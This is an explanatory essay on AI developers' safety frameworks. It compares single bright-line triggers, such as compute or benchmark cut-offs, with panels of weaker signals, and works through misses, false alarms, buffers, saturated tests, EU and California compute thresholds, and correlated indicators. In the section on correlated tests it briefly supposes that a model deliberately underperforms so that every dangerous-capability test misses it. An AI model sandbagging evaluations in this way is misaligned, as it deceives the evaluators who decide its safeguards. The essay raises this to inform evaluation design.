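# Bright-line triggers and signal panels in frontier AI safety frameworks

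## What do safety frameworks decide, and what are the two ways of deciding?

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding on safeguards. These policies cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, such as the models behind the leading chatbots and coding agents. Most frameworks deal with a few risks: help in making biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other dangers arrive sooner. Developers usually handle more common harms, such as biased or false answers, under separate policies.

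Safety frameworks guide a company's decisions about whether to release a new model, to whom and with what protections, and in an extreme case whether to continue training it. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, gives two reasons for setting thresholds in advance. Some safeguards take a long time to build, and safety decisions may become ad hoc without preset thresholds.

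### What a framework contains

A developer first needs a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example for biological weapons in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): the ability to advise a malicious actor so well that the actor would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

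Evaluations, the tests that show how near a model is to the threshold, are harder. In the ideal experiment, as Karnofsky describes it, determined people with no relevant training would get basic equipment and the model, try to make and release a weapon, and be compared with a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use proxy tests, measurable tasks whose results stand in for the capability that the threshold describes. A few are expensive, such as laboratory trials in which novices work with a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen, but most are cheap, such as sets of biology questions. A model that does badly on easy questions probably can't replace an expert adviser. A good score is much weaker evidence that it can, because answering questions is very different from guiding a stranger through lab work.

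There are two main kinds of safeguards. With the first, the developer stops users from getting dangerous help by training the model to refuse, or by monitoring requests and reporting the harmful ones. The second kind protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who obtains them can undo the refusal training.

Finally, someone has to make decisions at more than one point. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds in sequence. The developer first asks whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability and, if it has, whether the safeguards now make it acceptable to release the model or train it further. The second question requires judgment even where the capability threshold is precise, because the developer has to combine the capability results, the expected strength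 of the safeguards and society's ability to withstand the harm. Frameworks do not always make clear who makes that judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparative review of AI companies, credits five large developers with fuller frameworks but finds that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

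### The if-then commitment

An if-then commitment ties the parts together. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further training until they are. METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that companies build their policies this way in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023). It wanted each company to state which observations would show that going further was unsafe, which protections would contain the danger, and how it would catch early warnings. It also wanted each company to say whether it was prepared to pause if capabilities advanced beyond what its protections could handle, and how outsiders could check that it had kept its commitments. METR presented this as a first step that companies could take themselves, not as a substitute for regulation.

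If-then commitments were attractive partly for political reasons, because people who disagreed about how soon dangerous models would arrive could support the same commitment. Those who expected such models soon could expect it to produce real safeguards before long, while those who thought the worry premature could expect it to require little more than some testing.

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or deployment setting. The commitments' only guidance on method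 is that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." They don't specify who should make that assessment or whether it should rely on arithmetic or judgment.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. Some of what companies first promised voluntarily is now law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for "measurable" risk tiers. The developer still chooses the thresholds under both texts, which METR lists alongside the company policies.

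### Bright-line triggers and signal panels

A bright-line trigger is a rule that requires a fixed response when a single predefined threshold is crossed. The EU's AI Act contains a clear example, although its threshold concerns computing power rather than capability. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of such models must evaluate them, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. The presumption applies even if nobody has assessed the particular model's dangers.

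A signal panel is a set of indicators, none decisive alone, that experts read together or a formula combines. For example, METR reports that to assess the biological risk of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how well it automated the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public benchmark of biology tasks. None of these results alone shows whether a novice could build a weapon with the model's help, so someone has to consider them all and reach a conclusion.

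### Three choices inside each arrangement

A framework's drafters can decide separately how many indicators to use, whether a formula or a person turns the indicators into a verdict, and whether to fix the response in advance. People often argue as if only two combinations were available, either one number with an automatic consequence or many signals that experts weigh before deciding what to do.

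A panel can be fully mechanical. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose measuring the danger of misuse by expected harm. For each route that an attacker might take, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and by the harm that a success would do. They make the calculation once with AI and once without, take the difference, and add up the differences over all routes:

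additional harm = sum over routes of [(attempts × chance of success × harm per success) with AI − (the same product) without AI]

As an invented example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year by one route, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $45 million, and the model accounts for the additional $25 million. A multiplier then adjusts that amount for how the model is released. It is 1 for open access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 if anyone can download the weights. Benchmark scores and similar indicators stand in for the model's ability in this calculation.

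The result is an aggregate score, a total computed from several indicators by a fixed formula, and a regulator could set a limit on it. The formula leaves no discretion once the inputs are chosen, but choosing them takes judgment. Anterola and colleagues use their own illustrative estimates for cyberattacks, and for biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support any figure. They intend the calculation to inform where thresholds should go, not to decide by itself whether a model is released.

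In the opposite case, people apply a single threshold purely by judgment. Microsoft, for instance, rates a model "High" for weapons risk if it gives a "meaningful uplift" to a moderately skilled person trying to make a known weapon. Microsoft sets no number for this threshold and says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. By contrast, METR observes that xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on benchmark numbers.

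| | A formula gives the verdict | People give the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | AI Act presumption: did training take more than 10²⁵ operations? | Microsoft's "High" level: is the uplift "meaningful"? |
| Several indicators | Expected-harm total of Anterola and colleagues | A team weighs novice trials, task results and benchmark scores |

The rows of the table are less distinct than they look. A threshold stated in words is usually assessed through several proxy tests, so a framework may have one threshold and a dozen indicators. A reader who counts only the thresholds will mistake a signal panel for a bright-line trigger.

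A framework can fix a threshold in advance and still leave the response open. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which presented Google DeepMind's first framework, described capability levels set in advance and early-warning tests for them, but the mitigation plan was to take account of the overall balance of benefits and risks. Karnofsky pointed out that the framework, unlike those of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, did not specify which safeguards went with which level, and that the company would work that out case by case. The reverse is also possible, as when a jury uses its own judgment to weigh the evidence but a statute dictates the sentence.

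Separating these choices makes the objections to each arrangement easier to understand. Someone who finds a trigger brittle may only be objecting to its reliance on one test, and adding tests to a fixed formula would address that without giving anyone discretion. More indicators would not reassure someone who fears that a company will talk itself out of expensive safeguards, because that worry is about discretion, either over the verdict or over what follows from it.

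### Misses and false alarms

A developer can judge a dangerous case safe, which is a miss, or judge a safe case dangerous, which is a false alarm. A miss could give anyone with an account expert help with a weapon. A false alarm wastes money and time, and it may hold back useful work, because some of the knowledge that helps a weapon-maker also helps medical research.

Thresholds on computing power produce both misses and false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such a threshold may let through small models with harmful capabilities while giving evaluators too many large models with only benign ones to assess. Capability tests produce both errors too. Testers may miss a capability if they prompt a model poorly or give it too few tools, and they may raise a false alarm if the model looks more capable than it is because it has memorised similar problems from its training data.

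Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better evidence reduces both. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that safeguards are due once tests suggest that the dangerous capability is fairly near, before it is clearly present. This reduces misses but causes more false alarms. In its original proposal, METR doubted that anyone could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early warnings without constantly raising false alarms.

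Some developers have already chosen to risk a false alarm rather than a miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. Even afterwards, it is hard to tell whether this was a false alarm, since the absence of an attack could mean that the safeguards worked or that they were never needed.

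### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. "Do not drive above 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when their content is set. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a court gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it. Rules usually take more work to create, while standards tend to take more work to use, both for people working out what they may do and for the adjudicator who later judges what they did. People are also more likely to conform to a rule when they can easily learn what it demands.

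In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates when a law's content is set from how complex it is. A simple speed limit and a complex tax schedule are both rules if lawmakers write them out in advance. The expected-harm formula would also be a rule, however many inputs it had, if someone fixed the inputs and the limit in advance. Microsoft's "meaningful uplift" looks like a single threshold but works as a standard. Kaplow also discusses how rules tend to cover too much or too little, which in a safety framework means false alarms and misses.

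Writing a rule takes effort once, while applying a standard takes effort every time, so rules are more efficient when cases are many and alike, as with speeding. Each company releases only a handful of frontier models a year, each model differs from the last, and a test that was informative for one may be too easy for the next. Judged on effort alone, standards therefore suit frontier models better. The comparison with law is limited, though, because a court that is not a party to the dispute decides what a legal standard requires. Under a voluntary framework, the developer writes the standard, applies it to its own product and bears the consequences of a strict reading. Outsiders have trouble checking the result because, as Anterola and colleagues note, companies often rely on internal proprietary tests.

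In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) consider whether regulators of frontier AI should use specific rules or broad principles. They treat the choice as a spectrum, on which different requirements can sit at different points and move over time. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles and becoming more rule-based as understanding improves, provided that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply from the start. This advice depends on several assumptions, including that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. Schuett and colleagues concede that anyone who rejects those assumptions may have reason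 to prefer more rules.

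## How does a bright-line trigger work, and where does it break?

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blanks policy for developers whose models are still behind the frontier, includes something close to a pure bright-line trigger. The developer writes in a maximum score for each of several benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, programming, biology and hacking. If a model reaches any one of these scores, a stricter set of measures takes effect immediately. Because a single score is enough, the list of benchmarks is not a signal panel.

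The stricter measures depend on a longer series of steps, which most safety frameworks share. The developer starts from a threat scenario, states a capability threshold in words, chooses proxy tests, sets a numerical cut-off, tries to get the model's best performance, determines whether the model has crossed the threshold, and responds. A mistake at any step carries through to the response.

### From a threat scenario to a threshold in words

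Developers and outside specialists work out who might attack, what the attackers would have to do, and where they would get stuck. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls these sticking points bottlenecks. For example, laboratory skill may be a bottleneck for a novice trying to make a biological weapon. If the specialists choose the wrong bottleneck, every later step measures the wrong thing. A model that cannot think up new pathogens may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. Attackers may also get past a bottleneck by combining two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical details, when neither would be enough alone.

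Scenarios can also make a threshold too strict. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less on how likely that harm was. Harm may be unlikely if attackers have no access to the model or society has strengthened its defences.

The developer then writes down the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared six developers' thresholds for biological weapons and found slight variations on one idea: the model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or release such a weapon, compared with what they could do without it. Nobody has agreed how much help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so the threshold is not a fixed line. Suppose that novices complete a harmless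 version of the lab work 5% of the time with the internet alone and 9% of the time with the model. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold, because the success rate has nearly doubled but more than nine in ten novices still fail. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers must use judgment, and that this makes one company's results hard to compare with another's.

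Developers also disagree about what "without it" means. In May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available. An up-to-date baseline can hide a growing danger. If public tools improve as fast as the models, each new model seems to add little, even as a novice using it can do more and more. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but after some years it no longer reflects what people can do without the model.

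### From proxy tests to a response

Proxy tests capture only part of the threat. For example, cybersecurity testers often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system, but these resemble real attacks only in some respects. The Frontier Model Forum adds that people often do too little to check whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.

The developer must next decide which score counts as crossing the line, which the Forum describes as one of the most challenging parts of such an assessment. Expert performance is a common reference point. If a novice with the model does far worse than a trained virologist on the key tasks, the bottleneck is probably still there. This comparison assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. METR's template is more cautious. Its cut-off on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory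 procedures, is significantly below the scores it lists for both human experts (79%) and OpenAI's older GPT-4o model (57%). The gap is a safety buffer, because the test is an imperfect stand-in and the testers may fail to get the model's best performance.

That second problem is elicitation. Testers have to deal with poor prompting, missing tools, and models that refuse to answer. Under METR's template, testers should try as hard as a malicious actor who had the model's weights, which could include training it further on harmful tasks. The Frontier Model Forum would match the effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically do. The same model could score differently under these two standards.

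Even good elicitation goes out of date, because users find better prompts and build better tools after release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as training it with five to twenty times the compute. METR's template therefore requires repeating the full evaluation at least every six months. It also requires one for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last model evaluated.

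Someone must then decide whether the model has met the trigger. In METR's template, staff write a report on what the model robustly cannot do, and an internal committee and an outside organisation decide which dangerous capabilities they can rule out. The reviewers still have to use judgment, but on a narrower question than whether the risk is worth taking. The developer also bears the burden of proof. If the reviewers cannot rule out a capability, the developer must put the safeguards in place or halt.

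The response can fail too. Safeguards chosen years ahead may turn out to be unsuitable or may not be ready in time. METR's template requires a developer to halt frontier development if it cannot confirm, within four weeks of starting the evaluation, that its security matches the model's capabilities. But for advanced cyberattack skills, the developer need only study whether the model could do disproportionate harm and, if so, "consider" further requirements. An automatic response is probably harder to write for skills that defenders need as much as attackers do.

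### Chance errors and safety buffers

Chance alone can put a model on the wrong side of a numerical line. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a score of 50 or more triggers stronger safeguards. A model that would answer 52% correctly over an endless supply of similar questions has a true pass rate above the line. If the questions are independent, its score will average 52, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 5. It will score 49 or less, and so be missed by the test, about 31% of the time. A developer who retested until a low score appeared would miss it more often.

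The table shows how adding a buffer by lowering the cut-off affects this model and a safer one with a true pass rate of 40%.

| Safeguards due at | Miss: the 52% model scores below this | False alarm: the 40% model reaches this |
|---|---|---|
| 50 correct | 31% | 3% |
| 45 correct | 7% | 18% |
| 40 correct | 0.6% | 54% |

A ten-point buffer almost eliminates misses for the more capable model, but it flags the safer model more than half the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a model is flagged. False alarms are a serious problem if a score of 40 means months of delay, and Anthropic later abandoned fixed buffers of this general kind. They matter much less if the score only prompts closer study. A lower cut-off with this limited consequence is called an alert threshold, and METR's template has developers publish theirs.

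A longer test reduces both errors. With 1,000 questions and a cut-off of 450, each of the two models would be on the wrong side less than one time in a thousand. But a longer test only reduces errors due to chance. Suppose a model could answer 60% of the questions with good tools, but only 45% with the testers' poor set-up. It would then fall below a cut-off of 50 on the 100-question test about 82% of the time, and below a cut-off of 500 on a 1,000-question test more than 99.9% of the time. Extra questions can't make up for weak elicitation, because they only give a more precise measurement of how the model performs with the poor set-up.

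### When a test saturates

METR recommends testing models on tasks that seem to be prerequisites for a dangerous capability, because a model that cannot do them very likely lacks the capability. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model has it, because many harmless models might also pass.

A benchmark is usually called saturated when the best models score almost perfectly and their scores no longer distinguish them. A test meant to rule out danger stops being useful earlier, as soon as models pass the cut-off. ProtocolQA had little room left even for the older models in METR's template. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73%, six points below the human experts.

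Under a strict bright-line trigger, the developer must now either respond as though the model were dangerous, which may be a false alarm, or change the rule by raising the cut-off or finding a harder test. Harder tests are often justified, and the Frontier Model Forum describes replacing saturated benchmarks as normal practice. But a company that chooses the new test after its model has passed the old one is setting the new threshold with knowledge of that result. METR's template allows a developer to add benchmarks or change the scores if a committee approves the change two weeks ahead and the developer publishes it. This lets outsiders see the change but not block it.

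### What to draw the line on

Many of these difficulties arise because capability is hard to measure, so a developer or regulator could base the line on something other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four kinds of threshold.

| Kind of threshold | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Easy to measure | Weak guide to danger |
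| Capability | The model gives clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen | Closer to harm than compute, and easier to measure than risk | Ignores how people will use the model |
| Outcome | The model would make a specified attack possible | Tied to a particular harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
| Level of risk | The yearly chance of a specified harm rises by more than a stated amount | Measures what people care about | Estimates are unreliable |

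Other industries use risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Aviation regulators can draw on accident data and well-understood failure modes, which nobody has for frontier AI.

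Koessler and colleagues still think risk thresholds are best in principle because these thresholds can express different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. A company using them would be less likely to tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from pathogens without noticing. For now, the paper recommends using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds. It advises against letting a risk estimate settle a decision alone until the estimates improve.

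### Compute thresholds in law

The purest bright lines now in law are thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶. The bill's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

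Checking such a threshold is mostly arithmetic. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 of these chips a week. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model or its data. The threshold is hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a less capable model. It also spares most small companies, since Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs roughly $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) attributes the use of compute thresholds in law mainly to how easily they pick out models that may be dangerous.

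The drawback of a compute threshold is that compute is only loosely related to danger. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, better prediction tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk, but none of these links is exact. Over time, improving algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. There is reason to raise it if experience shows that models just above it are harmless.

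The European threshold is already becoming outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that it dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. *Article 51* of the AI Act obliges the European Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress requires it. Experts and governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among that year's priorities. Californian officials have less power to adjust their threshold. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covers, and instead required the state's technology department to make annual recommendations.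 Companies can plan around a threshold that is hard to change, but it is more likely to become outdated.

Even counting operations requires deciding which training to include. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California's total includes later fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and other companies often do it many times.

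European law also leaves room for judgment around the threshold. A developer above it can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate other models itself. The threshold therefore determines who has to make the argument. This matters because, since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

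### The case for bright lines

A large part of the case for bright-line triggers is that they give developers advance notice. A developer that knows which score will bring new security requirements can forecast when its models will reach it. Under METR's template, staff work out how benchmark scores rise with training compute and regularly tell the chief executive when models are likely to reach a threshold. Under a policy of expert judgment, the security team may not know what the experts will ask for until the experts have met.

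A stated response also gives engineers something definite to build. In METR's template, a model that can help make chemical or biological weapons requires security against most cybercrime groups, and one that can automate AI research requires security against the leading state hackers. The developer publishes a timetable for reaching each level, so outsiders can see if it falls behind schedule before a dangerous model exists.

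Outsiders can check a bright line more easily than an expert judgment. If a company publishes its cut-off and its model's score, anyone can compare them, while checking an expert judgment means weighing evidence that may be largely confidential. However, a published score does not show that the testers tried hard enough. METR's template adds a yearly outside audit of whether the developer has complied with the policy.

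Finally, a bright line can help a company resist pressure. By the time it has to decide, the company has an expensive model ready to sell, and its competitors may be about to release theirs. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies then have strong incentives to argue that whatever risk they have found is acceptable. A limit set beforehand makes that harder to argue, and linking the limit to a response makes it harder to commission a risk estimate and then ignore it. They concede that some of the pressure shifts to the risk estimate, because a company that can't dispute the limit has more reason to produce a low estimate. The limit still helps somewhat if outsiders have enough access to repeat the measurement.

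All these advantages are greatest when a number alone determines whether the trigger has been met, as with training compute, but training compute is also the weakest guide to danger. Heim and Koessler suggest that crude measures should trigger requirements that are less burdensome and easier to reverse, while more accurate measures can justify more burdensome ones. By that reasoning, a single benchmark score is enough to require more testing automatically, but an automatic halt to development needs much better evidence.

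## How does a panel of weak signals work, and should a formula or an expert combine them?

If no single test can show that a model is dangerous, a developer can run several and see how far they agree. Suppose that one in ten models has crossed a capability threshold, and that an indicator gives a positive result for 60% of the models that have crossed it and 20% of those that have not. Among 1,000 models, the indicator would be positive for 60 of the 100 that have crossed and 180 of the 900 that have not, so 60 of the 240 models with a positive result would have crossed the threshold. A positive result therefore raises the probability from 10% to 25%, and a rule that imposed expensive safeguards after every positive result would be wrong three times out of four.

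### How weak evidence adds up

The strength of a result is its likelihood ratio, which is how often the result occurs in models that have crossed the threshold divided by how often it occurs in models that have not. Here a positive has a ratio of 60/20 = 3 and a negative has a ratio of 40/80 = ½. Bayes' rule combines independent results by multiplication:

new odds = old odds × ratio of first result × ratio of second result × …

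A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and one positive makes them 3 to 9, or 25%. If four out of five indicators are positive, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × ½ = 40.5. The odds become 40.5 to 9, and the probability is about 82%. Five positives would give 96%, and three 43%. Two would give only 11%, because the three negatives almost cancel them. A team that reports only its alarming results, or only its reassuring ones, will therefore get the wrong answer however good its tests are.

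This multiplication works only if the indicators are conditionally independent, meaning that one indicator firing does not make another more likely to fire, either among models that have crossed the threshold or among models that have not. If the five indicators are the same quiz with its questions in five different orders, the first positive guarantees the other four, so five positives give the same 25% probability as one.

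Doctors have the same problem when they combine tests for a disease. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* says that the multiplication "is wrong and will lead to incorrect inferences" when the tests depend on one another. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* reviewed 22 British health technology assessments. Sixteen of them considered combinations of tests, and most of those 16 either did not discuss dependence or assumed that there was none. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains that investigators can check the assumption of independence if they know who has the disease. AI developers mostly can't check it, because nobody knows for certain which past models could have helped a novice build a weapon.

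### When indicators partly repeat one another

Real indicators usually fall somewhere between independence and copying. Suppose that n tests measure the same ability, each with an error of the same size, and that the average correlation between their errors is r. In units of one test's error variance, the variance of the average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent tests it would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of indicators:

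effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten indicators with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 provide as much evidence as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Twenty are equivalent to about 1.9, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/r, which is 2. Suppose test scores follow bell curves and each of the ten results would triple the odds by itself. Together they multiply the odds by about 3^1.8, or 7, but a developer who treated them as independent would multiply by 3^10, or about 59,000. If the starting probability is 10%, the correct updated probability is about 45%, but the developer would calculate one above 99.9%.

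Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper limits on precision "remarkably low". The same limit applies to experts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* draws on their analysis and concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, because each additional one contributes so little. In economic forecasting, *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* found little gain from adding forecasters beyond the first five to ten.

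### Why AI tests tend to agree

Scores on AI benchmarks are strongly correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026 to analyse the 96 model configurations (models at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, and a single factor explained about three-quarters of the benchmarks' shared variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor, in ten benchmarks and 156 models, but its data came from the same leaderboard operator. The research group Epoch AI, using its own collection of results, found a median correlation of 0.73. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as within a category (0.79).

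These figures should not go straight into the formula for the effective number, because r is the correlation between errors and these are correlations between scores. Two thermometers with unrelated faults will still both read higher on hot days. Benchmark scores are correlated partly because newer models are better at most things, and Epoch AI notes that a wide spread of release dates raises its correlations. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the true fall could be zero. Zhu also cites a study of another leaderboard in which removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

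These studies all concern general benchmarks, but there are good reasons to expect correlated errors in tests of dangerous capabilities too. A model that reads and reasons well may pass several biology quizzes without being able to guide a novice through lab work, in which case all the quizzes raise a false alarm. Weak elicitation or a model that deliberately underperforms may cause all the tests to miss a dangerous capability.

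Why one factor dominates is still unclear. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. A single underlying ability might drive all the scores, or developers might be training for many separate skills because customers want them all. A second, smaller pattern in the scores weakly supports separate skills. Anthropic's Claude models of the time did better on agentic tasks, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, than their general level would suggest. If the skills are separate, a developer could build a model that is strong in biology and mediocre elsewhere, and general benchmarks would give poor warning of its strength in biology.

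Correlated tests can still be useful. Zhu tried to predict scores on four benchmarks of paid work and tool use from each model's other results. A single average explained 77% of the variation and a three-factor summary explained 81%, though the three-factor summary's advantage disappeared with some statistical methods. Still, a developer that already has several quizzes will probably learn more by adding evidence with different sources of error, such as a laboratory trial with novices or records of attempted misuse, than by adding another quiz.

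### Rules for combining indicators

The simplest rules count positive indicators. The table applies some of these rules to five independent indicators, each positive for 60% of models over the threshold and 20% of models under it.

| Strengthen safeguards if | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The only indicator used fires | 40% | 20% |
| Any of the five fires | 1% | 67% |
| At least two of the five fire | 9% | 26% |
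| At least three of the five fire | 32% | 6% |
| All five fire | 92% | 0.03% |

The main statistical argument for a panel is that requiring three positives out of five gives fewer misses and fewer false alarms than using one indicator. If the five indicators were copies of one another, every row of the table would show 40% and 20%, the same as for a single indicator.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the medical terms for the two extremes. Acting on any positive test is "believe the positive", and acting only when all the tests are positive is "believe the negative". METR's template for developers behind the frontier uses the first rule, since reaching one maximum score is enough. Each benchmark added to such a list reduces misses but makes a false alarm more likely. Requiring every indicator to be positive makes more sense when each one measures a different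 step that an attacker must complete. Meta's rule that all the enabling capabilities for a threat must be present is based on this idea, but one badly run test can still hide the danger.

The right number of positives depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 10%, so two positives out of five (11%) are just enough. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and one positive out of five (2%) is enough. Acting on a single positive looks crude, but it may be quite reasonable for catastrophic risks if false alarms are tolerable.

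Counting positive indicators treats them all as equally informative, while a weighted sum gives more informative ones more influence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the ideal weight for a positive result from an independent indicator is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. An indicator that is positive for 60% of models over the threshold and only 2% of those under it has a ratio of 30, so a positive result from it should get about three times the weight of one with a ratio of 3. Hospital early-warning scores are sums of this general kind, whereas auditors often use checklists of fraud warning signs to prompt their own judgment.

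Experts who combine the signals without a fixed rule may notice that two tests share a flaw, or that a strange result came from a broken tool. But two groups of experts may reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and so may the same group on different days.

### How experts have compared with formulas

Psychologists have studied this choice since Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl reviewed studies in which trained people and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, and the formulas generally did at least as well. By 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which the trained people had done better, and another psychologist soon disputed that one.

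The formulas in those studies had weights fitted to past outcomes. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) examines how much the fitting matters by comparing human judges with formulas whose weights were random (except that each indicator counted in the right direction), equal, or fitted to one set of cases and tested on another. The figures are correlations between prediction and outcome, so 1 would be perfect.

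| What was predicted | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students, by judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
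| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

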